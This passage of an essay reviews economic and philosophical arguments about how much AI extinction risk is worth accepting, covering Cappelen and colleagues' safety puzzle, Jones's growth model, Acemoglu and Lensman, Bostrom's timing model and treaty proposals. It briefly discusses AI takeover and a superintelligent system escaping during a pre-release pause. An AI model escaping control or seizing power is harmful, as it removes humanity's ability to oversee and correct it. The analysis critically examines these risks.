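1. AI will eventually fail disastrously. (They suggest counting any event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
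2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask which premise we should give up.

An optimist would deny the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The reply is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that the closer a system is to perfect safety, the harder it is to improve. Causing damage, by contrast, takes no precision. Using AI for defence doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker needs only one temporary advantage to do the damage.

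These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. As the mathematics of ruin showed, a disaster is certain in the long run only if the risks add up without limit. If people stopped making AI more powerful and kept improving the safeguards, the total risk could stay well below 100 per cent.

The other weakness is the focus on the first failure. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and that number doubles every year. Without a certain safety measure, AI first fails in year 3 and kills 80,000. With it, AI first fails in year 10 and kills about 10 million. If the early failure would have persuaded everyone to stop, the measure was a terrible mistake. But if people would have fixed the fault and carried on, AI without the measure might fail every three years, and the failure in year 12 alone would kill about 41 million. By about year 20, a failure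 would be large enough to kill everyone, with or without the measure.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that we might learn from a failure. They answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But a climber who falls starts again from the ground, whereas AI developers would start again from roughly where they were. So the argument depends on whether a small disaster would make people stop.

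The argument also gives accelerationists very little support. If failure is certain and gets worse as AI becomes more powerful, the obvious response is to reduce that power, and Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support a ban on some AI research. They object to safety work that makes a system look safe enough to expand, but not to most measures that only limit the damage, such as developing a medicine for a virus that an AI system might spread.

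### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to weigh the benefits and the danger in one calculation. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a model of how long to keep using an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones made up the 1 per cent figure for illustration.

Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI carries a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so it is worth continuing. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

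How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, it takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If risk aversion is twice as strong, a 57 per cent rise is enough, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the AI carries a 2 per cent risk a year, society should never start using it, because the expected loss is then 12 per cent and the gain still 10.

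Jones also considers AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start and may make people live longer. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking if AI brings rapid growth or unlimited wealth, with and without a halving of the death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
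|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Twice as strong | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Three times as strong | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth adds little to the value of life in the lower rows. With risk aversion twice as strong, a life worth 6 units today could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, so getting there at once isn't worth much risk.

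Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do as people get richer. They matter even more to someone who gives the future nearly as much weight as the present. With risk aversion twice as strong and unlimited wealth, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if it does. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when people live longer. But in a simpler example, where the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, society would still accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

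So the case for accepting a large risk depends on medical benefits rather than financial ones, and it assumes that only the dangerous AI can provide them. If specialised systems could halve the death rate without a risk of takeover, people could have that benefit with or without the dangerous AI, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the lower figures.

The model's treatment of extinction matters even more for the ruin-restricted principle. Jones counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Taleb and colleagues do count it as worse, because the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild.

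Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some delay was best in certain cases.

### Adopting slowly while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a less extreme danger. In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a technology such as generative AI at different times while society learns how much harm its misuse can do. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Jones explains that delay can be right in their model because the harm is partly irreversible.

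They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to a technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital system would gain 10 by adopting AI this year instead of next year, and that by next year everyone will know whether the AI is dangerous. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is. If so, hospitals that have already adopted it can't get rid of it, and they lose five times its productivity next year.

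| | Productivity next year | Expected loss from adopting now | Gain from adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 12 | 6 | 10 | Adopt now |
| Fast progress | 30 | 15 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting costs the same in both rows, but faster progress means being stuck with a more powerful technology if things go wrong.

Companies won't wait long enough on their own if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for the whole economy helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

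The result, like the option value of an uncleared forest, depends on learning about the danger before it is too late. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or bad medical advice, where other sectors can learn from a mistake in one. It is much less reasonable for a takeover, which could begin inside an AI company before any other sector had adopted the system. The model is therefore a good argument for the weak version of the principle, but it tells us little about ruin.

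### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom thinks developing frontier AI is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette with humanity, as critics of AI companies often describe it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously.

His simplest model considers only the people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy when

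(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits compare building superintelligence now with never building it, and he doesn't treat them as a recommendation. If safety research reduces the risk each year, it may be better to wait. The next table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

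| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14 years |
| By 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The second row is easy to check. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth in a year, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in 40. But in Bostrom's model about one person in 40 dies during that year, so waiting gains almost nothing. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, so waiting is well worth it. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

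That is an astonishing risk to call optimal, and it depends on several assumptions. One is the death rate. An average of 40 years left gives a rate of 1 in 40 only if people are equally likely to die at every age. In fact most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 a day is only about 1 in 130 of the population each year. Putting that rate into the same model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, lowers the best launch risk to about 6 per cent. Getting there from 20 per cent would take some 11 years instead of 8 months. (The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

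The best length of delay also depends on how much people discount the future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its level each year, it is best not to delay without discounting, but to delay 29 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. Even with that discounting, it is best not to delay if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

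In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest after a superintelligent system is built but before it is released, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many cases, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He assumes the system can't escape during the pause, and the plan would be a disaster if it could. He also finds that a fixed delay is worse than a plan that releases the system early if tests go well and later if they don't, provided the people in charge respect the results. Such a plan resembles a conditional burden of proof, but it allows far more risk than a regulator would normally accept.

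The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. A patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, but extinction also prevents later generations from being born. Bostrom notes that his earlier work reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting future people. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

A patient can also refuse surgery, but a launch would impose the same risk on the young as on the old and the sick, who have more reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he would gain more than most people from longer lives. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected others to quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom himself warns against this because the paper leaves out other important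 factors that would affect the best overall timing.

### Is anything we would give up as bad as ruin?

Bostrom's argument is also about ruin, but for individuals, because each person who dies while a cure is delayed is lost for good. Ordinary deaths don't amount to ruin for humanity, however many there are.

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, while each percentage point taken off the risk of extinction would save 80 million expected lives among people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 8 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5 per cent to begin with. Someone who counts only the living could therefore reasonably support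 a short pause and oppose a long one.

Lost economic growth is further from ruin. A country that adopts AI ten years late is poorer than it could have been, but it can still get the technology. Jones's figures also suggest that, for people with fairly ordinary attitudes to risk, even unlimited wealth isn't worth accepting more than a few per cent chance of extinction.

Protection against other causes of extinction is different, because giving it up could itself lead to ruin. Superintelligence might help us stop an engineered pandemic or prevent a nuclear war. Protection against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes is a weak reason to hurry. If the annual risk of extinction from them is below 1 in 100,000, as humanity's long survival suggests, a 50-year delay adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The risks that people create may be much higher, and Bostrom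 expects them to grow. But AI could also increase some of them, for instance by helping terrorists, so the case for hurrying depends on the net reduction in risk.

A pause could also lead to ruin if it never ended. Bostrom worries that a temporary ban might become permanent, or that governments would build a totalitarian system to enforce it. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove would be an absorbing barrier, whereas a later government could lift a ban. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more likely to produce such a dictatorship, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. They also accept that their treaty might fail, and that world leaders could then have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of building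 it themselves.
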